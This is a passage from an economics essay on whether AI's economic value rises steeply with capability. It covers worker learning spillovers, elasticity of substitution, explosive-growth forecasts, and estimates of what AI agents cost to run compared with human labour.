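| 1 | 87.5% | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 75% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 3.2 |

Automating the last task saves nearly three times as much time as automating the first. Stronger spillovers widen the gap. If the worker's speed always equals the share of the workflow still done by hand, automating the first three tasks saves nothing, and automating the fourth saves all eight hours.

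Trammell also claims that automating two jobs can have more than twice the effect of automating one. For this to happen, machines must learn from experience as people do, including from one another's experience, and each must master a wider range of tasks than any single person. An AI system could do every task in a workflow accurately without meeting either condition.

His result concerns the number of automated tasks, not capability. If each tenfold increase in compute let AI take over one more task in the table, a thousandfold increase would raise the hours saved from 1.1 to 8, or about sevenfold. After that, the worker would have no time left to save. For a single job, learning delays the gains and may make them sudden, but their total can't exceed the cost of the work. Marginal Revolution takes the theory as a reason to expect slower economic growth from AI than the power of the models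 suggests, possibly followed by the effects arriving all at once.

### The Shen and Tamkin experiment

Trammell cites an experiment as support for his theory. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a full solution on request. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

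The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly wider gap in its summary, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest difference was on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin suggest they learned by fixing them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Four participants who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the method.

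The quiz results support Trammell's premise that people learn from doing a task themselves, but they don't establish his conclusion about time. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin attribute the small size of the saving to the time participants spent writing questions to the assistant, which took some of them up to 11 minutes. In Trammell's theory, the programmer loses time later, when debugging unfamiliar code. Testing that would mean timing people as they repaired AI-written code and code they had written themselves.

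Other experiments have produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse later without it, mainly when they had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gains going to people who had used it to explain concepts. An employee who studies what the AI produces may therefore keep much of the knowledge that Trammell's theory assumes is lost, though studying takes time.

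Evidence from before AI agents became widespread suggests that spillovers between tasks can be large at work. Liu studied software teams on the code-sharing site GitHub when it introduced a feature that spreads tasks evenly across team members. Teams that adopted the feature became less specialised, and their output rose by 21% in quantity and 4% in quality. Communication within teams also rose by 13%, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from what people learned by doing a wider range of tasks.

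The loss may also build up over a career. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which workers gain the experience they need for senior tasks by doing junior ones. Automating the junior tasks may then leave fewer people able to do the senior work that machines can't. A firm that measured only this year's savings would miss that later shortage.

### Half-automated jobs and radiology

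The theories predict opposite effects on how well people do the remaining tasks. In the reallocated-time example, automating half the job with machines as good as the worker doubles the quality of both remaining tasks and quadruples output. In the learning example, automating half the job slows the worker down by a quarter and saves only a third of the day. When AI takes over the rest, the learning theory predicts a larger saving than from the first half. The reallocated-time theory predicts lower output from each set of tasks, unless the machines outperform a worker who can concentrate on a few tasks.

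Both effects can occur in the same job. If automating two of the four tasks halves the worker's productivity on the other two, the lost learning cancels the benefit of the extra time, and output does not change. If productivity falls by a quarter, output rises to 2.25 times its original level, compared with 4 times with no loss of productivity.

AI does a central task in radiology well but has not replaced radiologists. Imas reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, and that 66% of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly for taking notes and supporting diagnosis. According to Imas, the radiology tools handle routine pattern recognition, which frees doctors for complex cases, conversations with patients and clinical judgment.

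That description matches the focus effect, but the figures don't prove it. The number of approved tools is a poor measure of how much hospitals use them, and the 66% covers doctors in general, not just radiologists. The learning theory also predicts that radiologists keep their jobs while AI does part of the work. It implies that they have a reason to keep reading routine scans, since the practice may help them recognise unusual ones. Shen and Tamkin cite a warning that medical professionals who train with AI may not develop the visual skill to identify some conditions. Hospitals might also keep radiologists because someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

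To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to measure the same radiologists' speed and accuracy before and after their hospital introduces a tool, on the kinds of cases the tool leaves to them. Improvement would support the reallocated-time theory, and deterioration would support the learning theory. The number of radiologists isn't enough to tell which is right, because it also depends on the demand for scans.

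An older case fits the focus effect somewhat better. Freund and Mann (2025) write that after factories introduced power looms, large numbers of weavers continued to work but spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms at once.

### When firms redraw jobs

Both theories treat a job, or a cluster of tasks within it, as a unit, but firms can change which tasks belong together. Suppose four employees each do the same four two-hour tasks every day, and AI takes over two of those tasks. If the tasks are independent, the firm can give the remaining 16 hours of daily work to two employees and save two salaries. Automating half the work then brings half the possible saving, so the returns are no longer convex.

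However, splitting up a job creates extra work. In the model from *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, an employee who takes over part of a job has to reconstruct what was done before. If that adds four hours a day in the example, the firm still needs two and a half employees after the first half of the automation, which saves one and a half salaries. The second half saves the other two and a half. When work is harder to hand over, more of the savings come from automating the last tasks.

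The objection is most serious for Gans and Goldfarb's set-up. In the four-task example, four people who each do the whole job produce 4 units between them. If each spent all day on one task, they would produce 4⁴, or 256 units. The firm should therefore split the job even without machines, unless something outside the model keeps the tasks together.

Trammell's theory gives such a reason. If debugging depends on having written the code, giving the debugging to a separate employee loses the same knowledge as giving the coding to AI. A firm can rearrange jobs along the boundaries between workflows, but splitting a workflow raises its costs. The thresholds would then apply to workflows, and job titles would be a poor guide to them. In Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains, firms choose job boundaries and automation together, and they likewise weigh the gains from specialisation against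 the cost of coordinating more people.

Automation can also make jobs broader. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a machine tends to split a job if it has standardised interfaces that let others easily use its output, and tends to broaden a job if operating the machine requires knowledge the employee already has. How pay changes depends partly on which tasks are left. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the remaining work gains or loses value according to whether automation raises or lowers the expertise it demands. For example, a bookkeeper who hands over data entry keeps the work that fewer people can do, while one who hands over the difficult judgments competes with many more applicants.

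Firms can also redesign the work to eliminate some of the remaining tasks. Imas describes "dark warehouses" outside the United States that operate around the clock with very few people, in buildings designed for machines from the start. Their owners didn't need robots that could do everything a worker does in an ordinary warehouse. A list of the tasks in today's jobs may therefore overstate how capable machines must be to replace a worker.

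## How task thresholds add up across an economy

Thresholds in single jobs may or may not add up to a steep curve of economic value against AI capability for the whole economy. Tasks in different industries are complements, as they are within one job, so automating the last few can add far more value than automating the first few. But tasks reach their thresholds at different levels of capability, and many small jumps at different points add up to a smooth curve that eventually flattens.

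### The substitution formula

Economists usually describe complementarity with one number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. If σ is 0.5, firms respond to a 1% rise in the relative price of a task by using about 0.5% less of it relative to other tasks. When σ is below 1, the economy needs some of every task, and no amount of one can fully replace another. If y is the amount of each task, total output Y is

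Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, output is one divided by the average of 1/y. If y starts at 1 for every task, output is also 1. If AI then takes over half the tasks and supplies them without limit, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks. The workers who did them move to the other half, where y doubles and 1/y falls to 0.5. The average of 1/y over all tasks is then 0.25, so output is 4.

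The general case works the same way. If AI takes over a share f of the tasks, their terms in the average vanish, because the exponent is negative. The workers spread over the remaining share, 1 − f, and raise y there to 1/(1 − f). Output is then

Y = [(1 − f) × (1 − f)^((1−σ)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation. The σ of 0.3 comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and the σ of 0.61 is the default in a model by Epoch AI.

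| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.5, workers do not move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 | 100 |

At σ = 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100, and automating 90% of the remaining tasks multiplies it by 100 again. Output is therefore strongly convex in the automated share.

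The last column shows how much of the gain in output depends on displaced workers moving to other tasks. If they produce nothing after AI takes their tasks, the exponent falls from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). In the half-automated economy, unlimited machine work doubles output, and moving the workers to the remaining tasks doubles it again.

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use the smaller exponent in thought experiments. Software accounts for about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They also consider AI that does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid labour, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by about 19%. But if the economy could use the freed third of its inputs equally well in other tasks, the larger exponent would give a rise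 of 78%. The true figure depends on how well former analysts and programmers could do nursing or building work.

### Limits on machines, energy and land

Real gains would be far smaller than the largest numbers in the table, because machine labour is never unlimited. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a version of the formula for a limited supply. It describes AI research, but the algebra applies to any set of complementary tasks. Let X be the amount of work the machines can do, as a multiple of what the human workforce can do. At σ = 0.5, output becomes

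Y = 1 / (f²/X + (1 − f)²)

up to a maximum of 1 + X, the combined labour of people and machines. If the machines can do ten times as much work as the workforce, automating half the tasks raises output 3.6-fold instead of 4-fold, and automating 90% raises it 11-fold instead of 100-fold. Automating 99% still gives 11, because there aren't enough machines to benefit from the extra tasks. Even with a hundred times the workforce, output at 99% automation is 101 times its starting level, not 10,000.

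Production also needs inputs other than labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. In the Epoch AI model, output depends on labour tasks, capital such as buildings and equipment, and a factor in fixed supply such as land. Suppose each 1% increase in labour tasks raises output by 0.6%. If the other inputs do not grow, a 100-fold increase in labour tasks raises output only 16-fold, and a 10,000-fold increase raises it 250-fold. Investment can add buildings and power stations, but building faster costs more.

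The substitution formula can be roughly checked against US history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67% to 19%. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a sixfold rise in output per worker from that change. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year over the long run, or roughly fourfold over 73 years. The comparison is loose because other things also changed and the automation estimates are weak. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

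### Many thresholds make a smooth curve

The substitution formula takes the automated share of tasks as given. We can relate this share to capability by assuming that each task has a threshold, the level of capability at which handing it to AI becomes worthwhile. At any level of capability, the automated share is the share of tasks with thresholds below that level. If the tasks are independent and equally valuable, total value rises in proportion to that share.

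One firm may see a sudden jump in value when AI crosses the threshold for its main task, but each such jump is small compared with the economy. Even truck drivers of all kinds, about 3 million people, make up only around 2% of American workers. Total value is convex in capability only while each step in capability crosses more thresholds than the step before.

The next table assumes that thresholds follow a bell curve centred on a capability of 50, with about two thirds of them between 40 and 60. The last two columns add complementarity, with σ = 0.5 and workers who move freely.

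| Capability | Share of tasks past their threshold | Output with unlimited machine labour | Output with machine labour ten times the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 16% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 50% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 84% | 40 | 10.4 |
| 70 | 97.7% | 1,930 | 11 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 549,000 | 11 |

With independent tasks, the gains from successive steps are about 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 percentage points. Value is convex in capability up to 50, where the bell curve peaks, and concave after that. An investor who saw only the first three gains might expect them to keep growing, although by then capability has already passed the thresholds for half the tasks.

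Complementarity can overturn this result. If machine labour is unlimited, output keeps accelerating long after the peak, because each of the few remaining tasks limits what all the others can produce. When the supply is limited, output accelerates only slightly longer than it would if tasks were independent. The step from 50 to 60 adds the most, and the step from 60 to 70 adds almost nothing.

A sudden jump in total value would require many thresholds to lie close together. If the bell curve were five times narrower, the automated share would go from 16% to 84% between a capability of 48 and 52. Thresholds might cluster like this if many tasks require the same ability that AI lacks, such as learning on the job or handling objects. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human at physical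 work around 2030, which would make a wide range of tasks automatable at about the same time.

The position of the peak depends on the scale used to measure capability, as does any claim of convexity. For spending decisions, the most useful scale is the logarithm of compute.

### From compute to the automated share

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy using this scale. It measures capability by the effective compute behind the best AI system, with an allowance for extra inference. Below a lower limit, the automated share of tasks stays at its starting value. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share, until AI can do every task at an upper limit. Task thresholds between the limits are therefore spread evenly on this scale instead of forming a bell curve.

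Users of the model choose the upper limit and the distance between the two. Epoch AI offers a wide range because nobody knows the true values, so the straight line is an assumption. Users can also choose whether workers move freely to the remaining tasks or can't move at all.

Suppose the automated share of tasks starts at 10% and full automation takes nine tenfold increases in effective compute, each adding ten percentage points. With σ at 0.5, free movement and unlimited machine labour, going from 10% to 20% automated raises labour input by 27%. Going from 50% to 60% raises it by 56%, and going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Although labour input is strongly convex in the automated share, returns to compute diminish until less than about 9% of tasks remain to be automated, when the elasticity of labour input with respect to compute passes 1. The early steps could still be good investments,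 since 27% more labour input across a whole economy would pay for a lot of computing.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead derives the automated share from time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its 50% time horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours that goes into tasks shorter than the horizon. Above four hours, he finds that the human share falls as a power of the horizon, h:

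1 − f is proportional to h^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work. As shares of the work that remained before the first doubling, the first automates about 60%, the second 24% and the third about 10%. If tasks are independent, this is the concave part of the curve.

Complementarity again reverses the result. If σ is 0.61 and AI labour is unlimited, each doubling of the horizon multiplies research output about tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Combining that figure with Tadepalli's gives an elasticity of research output with respect to training compute of

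1.31 × 0.45 / (1 − σ)

This is about 1.5 when σ is 0.61, so returns to compute are increasing. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it is 0.84, so returns are diminishing. Returns switch from diminishing to increasing at a σ of about 0.41.

Neither value of σ is well established. Tadepalli points out that nobody has estimated how easily AI can substitute for human researchers across research tasks, and he takes 0.61 from GATE. The exponent of 1.31 is also uncertain because it is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours in METR's test suite. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52. At that value, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and returns to compute are diminishing even when σ is 0.61. METR also chose the tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those in a real laboratory. The calculation covers only AI research, and no comparable distribution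 of task lengths exists for the whole economy.

### The case for explosive growth

So far, the gains from automation have been increases in the level of output. A stronger claim is that AI could accelerate growth itself. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on GATE, argued that AI that can broadly replace human labour could raise economic growth about tenfold. They considered this plausible but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

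An economy can turn extra output into more computers faster than into more adult workers. If AI does the work, the extra output can be invested in more machine workers, which raise output again. Some of those workers do research that improves the machines. Since everyone can use a new idea at once, doubling workers and machines while also improving their methods more than doubles output. Each round of investment can then bring faster growth than the last.

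Tadepalli analyses a narrower version of this loop, in which AI speeds up AI research while hardware and human staff stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles both the output that researchers could reach with unlimited AI labour and the actual supply of AI labour. In his central estimate, a doubling of effort raises the potential output about 11-fold and the supply about 2.1-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. That figure is not the probability that progress would keep accelerating, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates. The supply of AI labour was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, so a system that can do more tasks may add little unless it also needs less compute to run.

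### Bottlenecks and the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti accept the feedback loop but expect it to work slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier attributed this to Baumol's cost disease. As an economy gets better at some tasks, essential tasks that are hard to improve take up more of its spending and increasingly limit its growth. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's example that a modern desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

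The substitution formula shows what sustained growth requires. If x is the yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people, growth from automation is

growth = x / (1 − σ)

A human share that halves every ten years therefore produces steady growth, even though the number of tasks automated each decade keeps shrinking. For growth to accelerate, the human share has to fall by a larger percentage each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2023.

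They simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If past patterns continue, annual growth rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are a sign that the model has broken down, but the simulation shows that complementarity delays an explosion without necessarily preventing it. These numbers are preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from about a month later, gives faster growth for the computer-industry case, including a growth rate of 13% that Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

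Jones and Tonetti compare futures in which machines eventually do every task, never do 3% of them, or approach full automation without reaching it. If AI continues past patterns, growth looks the same in all three for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the fully automated economy, while the economy with permanent human tasks slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

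Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, are more pessimistic about the speed of automation. In their model, machines improve at a task by learning from data, which the economy produces only by carrying out that task. More data brings diminishing gains. In one numerical example, ten times the data makes machines about 1.6 times as productive. If tasks are complements, machines eventually take over almost everything, because workers doing the scarce tasks keep generating the data needed to automate them.

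The takeover keeps slowing, however. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time, it falls from 10% in year 10 to 5% in year 20 and 2.5% in year 40, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The percentage rate of decline, x, and its contribution to growth both approach zero. People keep many of the last tasks even though machines could do them, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

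Data from one task can also help machines with similar tasks, so several tasks may cross their thresholds sooner and at about the same time. But Farboodi and colleagues show that this can make automation uneven. A core of closely related industries automates quickly and produces data that mostly helps those same industries, while the rest of the economy lags behind. Rapid gains in software might then be a poor guide to when construction or care work would see gains.

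Their result changes when the economy can invest in more machines. Growth then becomes explosive in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and data brings steeply diminishing gains, but wages stagnate in the long run. Growth can therefore be explosive while the last tasks are automated slowly, though much depends on whether the supply of machines can keep growing as fast as investors would like.

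The largest disagreement is about x. METR's horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, Tadepalli's central estimate implies that the human share of AI research work falls by about 92% a year, while Jones and Tonetti's historical figure for the whole economy is 1.7%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a horizon measures what AI can do in a test, while the historical figure reflects what firms automated, and firms adopt new methods slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, but optimists who accept bottlenecks can still predict fast growth if they expect the human share to vanish quickly.

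Bayesian Investor takes that position and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once people no longer do the essential tasks, and later limits will come from things like energy. The forecast assumes that the trend in METR's software tests will extend to physical work, and the post supports this with a few robotics demonstrations. Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast extends a historical record that ends in 2023, before AI agents became widespread. Neither the software tests nor the historical record covers the period when a change in x would first be visible.

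## What each gain in capability costs to run and to build

Most of the calculations so far have treated AI as free to run. When running it costs money, convex value justifies more spending only if costs rise more slowly than value. Suppose an agent costs $5 to run on a one-hour task that a person would do for $100. If the agent's cost doubles whenever task length doubles, it always costs 5% as much as the person, and the saving grows in proportion to task length. If the agent's cost quadruples instead, the saving peaks at $500 on a ten-hour task and disappears at 20 hours, when the agent and the person both cost $2,000.

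A developer pays once to train a model and can spread that expense over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If longer tasks need disproportionately more inference, selling more of them doesn't reduce the inference cost of each one.

### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined how running costs had changed as time horizons grew. Over seven years, the leading models' parameter count had risen about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Together these increases suggest about 400 million times as much computation per task, though researchers had also found large efficiencies.

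Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If the horizon and the task cost both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the task cost grows faster than the horizon, the trend in time horizons increasingly reflects work that nobody would pay for. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing.

Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending on its tests, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes continues far beyond that point. He instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the cost of the tokens it uses. He marked two points on each curve. The first is the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before this point and by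 less than 1% after it. The second is the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that this definition is somewhat arbitrary.

The human engineers on the chart cost at least $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). Hourly costs rise steeply towards the end of each curve. Grok 4 reaches $13 an hour where its final plateau begins, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much.

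Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical uses of agents to fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models, that he didn't calculate a trend line or plot costs against release dates, and that some curves jump at the end because certain models answer only when their budget is about to run out. METR had also estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, an older model, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been several times cheaper than estimated.

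### Cost ratios in METR's test runs

In a 2026 forum post, a critic of Ord's method used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each run, the critic multiplied the number of tokens by the model's price and divided by the human cost of the same task. The resulting cost ratio is below 1 when the agent is cheaper.

The critic looked at the tasks each model had completed that were close to that model's 50% horizon. For the leading models, the median ratio of model cost to human cost was roughly 3%, or $3.60 an hour against Ord's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer. This ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks a given model completed, the ratio was also no higher for longer tasks.

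The critic then asked how quickly horizons would have grown if employers had refused to pay more than a set fraction of human cost. A model's "affordable" horizon is the longest task it has at least an even chance of completing within that limit. Affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no limit or a limit of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The strictest limit allows an agent $3.75 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. It excluded some models, but enough recent ones met it that the trend barely changed.

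### Why the two estimates differ

The costs on Ord's chart are budgets, the most a model may spend on any single task. METR counts a run that hasn't finished within the budget as a failure. Most successful runs cost much less than the budget, so dividing the budget by the horizon overstates the cost of a typical success.

METR's curve fitting adds to the problem. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes with much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those too. In the critic's example, GPT-5's hourly cost is in effect the cost of completing a four-hour task divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours. This mismatch in length alone inflates the result 2.5 times. Much of the remaining inflation comes from variation between runs, because the budget must cover expensive successes as well as typical ones. GPT-5's median cost for completing tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but it needed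 a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

The critic calculates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the overstatement varies this much, it could create a trend or hide one. Ord's rising trend also relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR estimated.

The critic's figures probably understate the cost of agents because they leave out failed runs, and at a given task length, models may succeed mainly on the tasks that need few tokens. This selection probably also explains why cost ratios appeared to fall as tasks got longer. Including failures raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but made little difference for most other models. The overall trend stayed flat, and ratios were also below 1 at the 80% horizon.

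AI could still save money even if failures were expensive. If a successful run costs 3% as much as human labor, a failed run costs five times as much as a successful one, and half of all attempts fail, each completed task costs 18% as much as human labor. For many tasks, checking a successful run would cost more than the run itself. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a successful run on a two-hour task costs about $7, while ten minutes of the engineer's time to check it costs $20.

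METR's data doesn't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive tokens it writes, so the critic took a simple average of the two prices. Differences in the software that runs the agents also make costs hard to compare across models. These problems could change the 3% figure considerably, but they would produce a false flat trend only if they affected newer models differently than older ones.

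*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a 2026 forum post, separates two reasons for a rising computing bill. An agent may use more compute because its task is longer, just as a person would need more hours, or because it uses more compute for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second brings its cost closer to a person's. The post attributes most of the progress in 2025 to models that could do longer tasks at a similar cost relative to a person's. One exception was the work behind the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more compute relative to human cost.

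The critic's method gives a better estimate of what completed tasks cost, while Ord's curves are more useful for deciding whether to raise a budget. An agent can complete tasks very cheaply and still gain almost nothing from a larger budget. A constant ratio of AI cost to human cost removes one objection to convexity but does not itself make value convex, since the saving then grows only in proportion to the human hours replaced.

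The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR warns that its horizons correspond to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, not an employee who already knows the project. If such an employee needs only a third of the time, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 9%. METR's tasks are also neater than most paid work, where an agent may need more attempts and more supervision.

### When a larger budget stops paying

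METR (2026) reports that many results on inference compute show roughly logarithmic returns, and proposes that benchmarks could subtract an agent's costs from the value of what it achieves. For open-ended work, such as making a program faster, a related measure in METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice on a smaller budget, and the person on a larger one.

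METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, each 1% improvement seems to take a person about 16 hours, which METR values at roughly $2,500, at $150 an hour. The agents started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, and METR spent more than $10,000 on their attempts.

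Repeat tests showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was only noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a news report on the method. At METR's rate, people could have made the 1.5% improvement for about $3,750. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

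An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget can fail to beat the same person on $10,000, even with ten runs. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, spending more on it helps little, even though a person could still find others. A sensible employer would switch to people before reaching the expenditure horizon, when the next dollar buys as much improvement from a person as from the agent.

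Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money. A more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper but would probably not increase the largest improvement they could find. METR also tested agents only without human help, and The Decoder notes that the test left out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Better models may find more kinds of improvement. If an agent's returns no longer fall faster than a person's, the two curves may never cross, and the agent could be the better choice at any budget.

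### The price of the last errors

Instead of paying for more inference, a firm can pay for a more accurate system. It might fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how much accuracy a firm should buy. In simplified notation, its total cost is

W(1 − δr) + κ

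where W is the cost of doing the task by hand, δ is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, r is the share of that work the system actually saves, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. A more accurate system raises both r and κ. Because accuracy has diminishing returns to data and compute, κ rises more and more steeply, and the firm may do best to stop before r reaches 1. People then do the rest of the work, an outcome that Li and colleagues call partial automation.

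The next table gives an example in which doing the task by hand costs $100,000 a year and AI could do all of it. The system costs nothing to run, and the cost of building it is the same however many firms use it.

| Labour saved | Cost to build | Total cost for one firm | Cost per firm if 10 share | Cost per firm if 100 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $22,000 | $20,200 |
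| 95% | $50,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 | $5,500 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |

A firm that builds its own system should stop at 80%. Ten firms that share a system should pay for 95%, and a hundred should automate the task completely. Removing the last errors costs the same in each case, but firms that share a system split the cost.

To estimate real costs, Li and colleagues studied computer vision tasks that involve classifying images. They assume that the time a person spends on a task is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy. Suppose a biologist must identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and AI narrows the list to five. The uncertainty falls from ln 500 to ln 5, so by this measure AI has done 74% of the work. The assumption draws on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose as entropy rose. It may fail if the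 last five species look alike and telling them apart takes most of the biologist's time.

The researchers fine-tuned vision models in 80 configurations and fitted a curve to the results. In one comparison, the larger configuration used four times the data and about a hundred times the training compute. This raised the labour saved from 80% to 91% when the model chose between two categories, and from 35% to 75% when it chose among 500. The researchers combined the curve with wages, firm sizes and a survey of 3,778 people about error rates in 420 tasks.

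If every firm builds its own systems, AI saves 10.8% of the labour cost of the visual work it could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. Most of the remaining work isn't worth automating, because one firm's savings can't cover the fixed costs, and more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. If the whole economy shares one system for each task, the saving rises to 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation.

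Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but that result reverses when firms share a system. They treat an economy-wide system as an upper limit and consider sharing within an industry more realistic. Even sharing within narrow industry groups raises the total saving to 96.7%. General-purpose language models already serve customers in many industries. Firms would find the last errors too expensive to remove mainly in specialised work, where few others could use the same improvements.

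The model also rules out most of the convexity discussed earlier, because removing the last tenth of the uncertainty saves no more labour than removing the first. In practice, the last improvement may let a firm stop checking the work or handing it between people and machines. Li and colleagues don't count gains from doing better work than people do. Their figures show how expensive accuracy can be, but not whether reaching a threshold would justify the expense. They also cover a small part of the economy, since automating all the visual work would save less than 4% of total US labour costs.

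### Falling prices

In "Three Observations", Altman estimated that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Other estimates are similar or higher. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a ninefold yearly fall, the slowest in a set of estimates by Epoch AI.

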